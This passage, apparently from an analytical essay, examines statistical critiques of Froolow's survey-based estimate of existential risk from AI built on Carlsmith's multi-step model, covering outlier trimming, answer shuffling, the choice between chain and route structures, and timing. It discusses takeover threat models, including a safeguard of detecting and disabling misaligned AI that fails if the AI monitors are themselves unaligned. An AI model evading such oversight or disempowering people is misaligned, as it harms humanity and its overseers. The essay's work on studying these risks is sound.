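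Froolow then removed the top 10% and bottom 10% of answers to each question, about four at each end. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%, and worlds with extremely low risk became much rarer. Nearly all of this change must come from removing the low answers, since very high answers barely affect the result when probabilities are multiplied.

Froolow called this an important limitation that he had completely overlooked. After the trimming, only the question about disempowerment still had answers that differed by a factor of ten or more, and he doubted that we know the other steps so well. He said that after a cancer drug trial, the best estimate may be that the new drug is 50% better than its rivals, while the data are still consistent with no benefit. He thought it would be radical to claim that we know more about AI than about a drug after a trial.

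That is a fair reason to keep the low values. But the range in a drug trial comes from patients, while the low values in the survey are a few people's best guesses, and bold ones. Another commenter remarked that anyone who could convincingly argue that one of Carlsmith's steps had a probability below 10%, without raising the others, would probably have won the fund's main prize. Some of these respondents may be right, but a summary figure that more than quadruples when we drop about a fifth of the answers is a poor guide to what the whole group believes.

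### Newer surveys

The choice of respondents may matter even more. One commenter compared Froolow's 1.6% with a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, in which the lowest answer was 1.9%. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The mean was 34% and the median 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not just AI, and the organisers had mostly invited people who already worked on these risks.

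Wider groups give lower estimates. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate among thousands of researchers in 2023 was 5% for something like human extinction, or 10% on one version of the question. In a forecasting tournament with specialists and people with strong forecasting records, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. Estimates therefore differ by orders of magnitude, as Froolow's method requires, if we ask enough different people.

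This is consistent with Froolow's argument that people go wrong when they give a single total. Almost everyone in his survey also put the overall risk above 1.6%. However, the totals from the 2026 summit are much less skewed than his simulated worlds. The mean of the summit totals is about 1.4 times their median, compared with at least three times in his base case.

### Keeping one person's answers together

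The simulation treats each person's answers as unrelated to one another, and a commenter used two imaginary forecasters, Aida and Bjorn, to show how much this can matter. Aida gives each of the six steps a 10% probability, so her overall risk estimate is one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, so his is about 94%.

If we trust everyone equally and keep each person's answers together, the average risk is 47%. If we mix answers from different people, as Froolow did with his respondents, the average for each step is 54.5%, and multiplying the six steps gives an average risk of 2.6%.

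| | Answers kept together | Answers shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 47% | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Share of worlds below 3% | 50% | 89% |

Shuffling gives 64 equally likely combinations, and only two of them match what Aida or Bjorn believes. In the other 62, Aida is right about some steps and Bjorn about the rest. Shuffling is reasonable if they disagree about each step for a separate reason. But they may disagree about one underlying question, such as how powerful AGI will be, in which case whoever is right about one step is probably right about the others.

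Froolow called this the strongest argument against his method. He still preferred 0.4% to 47% as a summary of the example, because an average of 47% treats Aida's one in a million as if it were about 1%. He added that both figures mislead and we should look at the whole distribution. But shuffling also changes the distribution, turning an even split between a safe world and a dangerous one into a large majority of low-risk worlds.

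Another commenter suggested a direct test. If people's answers to different questions are unrelated, then multiplying each respondent's own six answers should give much the same results as shuffling them. Froolow tried it:

| | Each person's own answers | Shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the columns wouldn't match exactly anyway. Froolow thought shuffling might be cutting his result by about half, but that an error of that size didn't invalidate it when people's estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. The error matters a lot for the contest, though, because the shuffled mean is well below the fund's 15%, while the mean of people's own totals is slightly above it.

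The geometric mean of odds moves less because a product of probabilities doesn't depend on how we group them. If Froolow had used a geometric mean of the probabilities instead, shuffling would have made no difference, apart from the effect of skipped questions. But odds are much larger than probabilities when the risk is high, so the geometric mean of odds rises a little when the pessimists' high answers stay together.

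The same pattern appears in the 19 answers below 10%. If they were scattered at random, about 16 of the 42 respondents would have given at least one, and almost nobody would have given three or more. Only ten people gave any, and three of them gave three or four each. Shuffling puts at least one of these answers in more than a third of the simulated worlds, although only 24% of respondents gave any.

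Froolow defended the method with a table of correlations between each pair of steps. It showed more correlation than chance would produce, mostly involving the question about alignment. More of the correlations were positive than negative, which he accepted as some evidence that people tend to be optimistic or pessimistic about every step. He judged the correlations too weak to overturn his conclusion, and the commenter who had invented Aida and Bjorn was partly reassured.

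The table is less reassuring than it looks because, with 42 respondents, a correlation needs to reach about 0.3 to be statistically significant. Weaker correlations can add up across the 15 pairs formed by the six steps. If every pair had a correlation of 0.2, the mean risk could easily be 50% higher than the shuffled figure. A third commenter objected that Froolow should have correlated the logarithms of the probabilities, since the model multiplies them.

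Froolow's other defence was a four-step version of the model. He merged disempowerment and existential catastrophe into one step, and merged deploying an AGI and giving it access to inputs that let it do a lot of damage into another. In this version, very low-risk worlds were somewhat less common, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed.

Froolow presented combining steps as a check on the model's structure, but combining two steps only multiplies two answers that each person had already given, so nobody's total changes. The simulation then shuffles four answers instead of six, which makes this a partial test of shuffling. The test leaves out the alignment question, where Froolow had found most of the correlation.

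Whether we should shuffle the answers at all depends on why people's answers to different questions are correlated. If some respondents are pessimistic by temperament and give high probabilities for every step, shuffling may remove a bias. But if they have noticed something that makes several steps more likely at once, shuffling discards real information. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

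### One chain or several routes

All of these reruns assume that a catastrophe requires a chain of steps and that breaking any one of them prevents it. Several commenters thought this assumption was pushing the risk down. One of them multiplied six probabilities drawn at random from between 10% and 90%, which amounts to knowing almost nothing about any step. The average risk is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, which matches Froolow's headline figure by coincidence. Describing the same catastrophe in four steps, with just as little known about each, raises the average to 6.25%.

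We can also model the steps to safety instead of the steps to catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that catastrophe happens by default and that several things all have to go right to prevent it. If people give each of six steps a 70% probability, the risk is 12% when the steps lead to catastrophe and 88% when they lead to safety. If Froolow's respondents had given the same answers about six steps to safety, his method would have skewed the results upwards, and about half of the simulated worlds would have a risk above 97%.

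A commenter who made this objection thought such a model would be just as biased as Carlsmith's, but in the opposite direction. He shared Carlsmith's worry that people underestimate the probabilities of the steps in a long chain. He suggested running the simulation on several models and weighting the results by each model's plausibility.

Another commenter argued that some of Carlsmith's steps aren't necessary. People might build AGI out of curiosity even without strong incentives, and someone might build a misaligned one even if alignment were easy. If we remove these two steps and keep the other survey averages unchanged, the product rises from 18.7% to about 26%.

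Froolow replied that a good model multiplies probabilities where every step is necessary and adds them where there are alternative routes. He said critics who believed in alternative routes should publish their own model instead of calling this one biased. That was a reasonable request, since he had found no other model with numbers. But the lack of a rival model doesn't make Carlsmith's structure correct, and people who see many routes to disaster may be less inclined to write their views as a list of steps. Froolow had hoped that a larger modelling project called MTAIR would provide another model, but he later wrote that he believed it had ended after FTX collapsed.

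Froolow himself identified one route to catastrophe that his model omits. The model assumes that there is only ever one AGI, but humans who contain the first may then have to contain a second. If each of two AGIs had a 57% chance of disempowering humanity, the survey's average, and those chances were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 82%. That change alone would raise the 18.7% to about 27%.

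Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, looked at how safeguards depend on each other in a different model, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Humanity survives in their model if any one of four safeguards works:

1. Technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research.
3. Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us.
4. We can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

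If we know nothing and give each safeguard a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. Grossi objected that the fourth safeguard probably relies on AI systems to watch other AI systems, which won't work if we have failed to align them. If half of the methods for detecting and disabling dangerous systems depend on aligned AI, the fourth safeguard has a 25% chance of working, and the risk rises to 9.4%. If a third of the methods depend on aligned AI and another third on a successful ban, the risk rises to 10.4%. A failed attempt at a ban could raise the risk further by holding back research on how to control AI.

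These numbers come from assuming equal chances wherever we have no information, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial. They illustrate how easily someone can write down 50% for a later step without thinking through what the earlier failures imply. The correction can also lower the estimated risk. If we add a fifth safeguard for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of, and give it a 50% chance of working, the risk halves to 3.1%. With four such safeguards, each with a 50% chance, it falls to 0.4%. Grossi concluded that we probably can't put a number, or even a range, on the overall risk without saying what we assume about these unknown safeguards.

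### Letting events happen in any order

Froolow addressed structural uncertainty in a follow-up essay for the Open Philanthropy contest. Carlsmith's model covers whether each step happens but not when. Froolow adapted it to simulate whether an AGI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government would come first. He drew the dates from his 2022 survey and ran the simulation thousands of times. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

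The fall comes from using individual forecasts instead of the typical one. The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, just too late. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution to come first, and a model that uses only the median dates leaves out those respondents. In this model, moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk, because researchers have longer to work on alignment.

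Froolow acknowledged that not all of the difference is good news, since in some runs another disaster happens first. He also assumed that alignment is solved all at once and that the risk then drops to zero. Some respondents may have already allowed for a timely solution when they estimated the later steps, in which case the model counts it twice. His change could only lower the risk, because he added only new ways for the AGI catastrophe not to happen. The essay supports his view that structure matters, but not the idea that a better structure would generally give a lower figure.

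Froolow fixed the probability of each step at its arithmetic mean, which gave a starting figure of 9.8% rather than 1.6%. He did this so that nobody could attribute the fall to his earlier sampling method.
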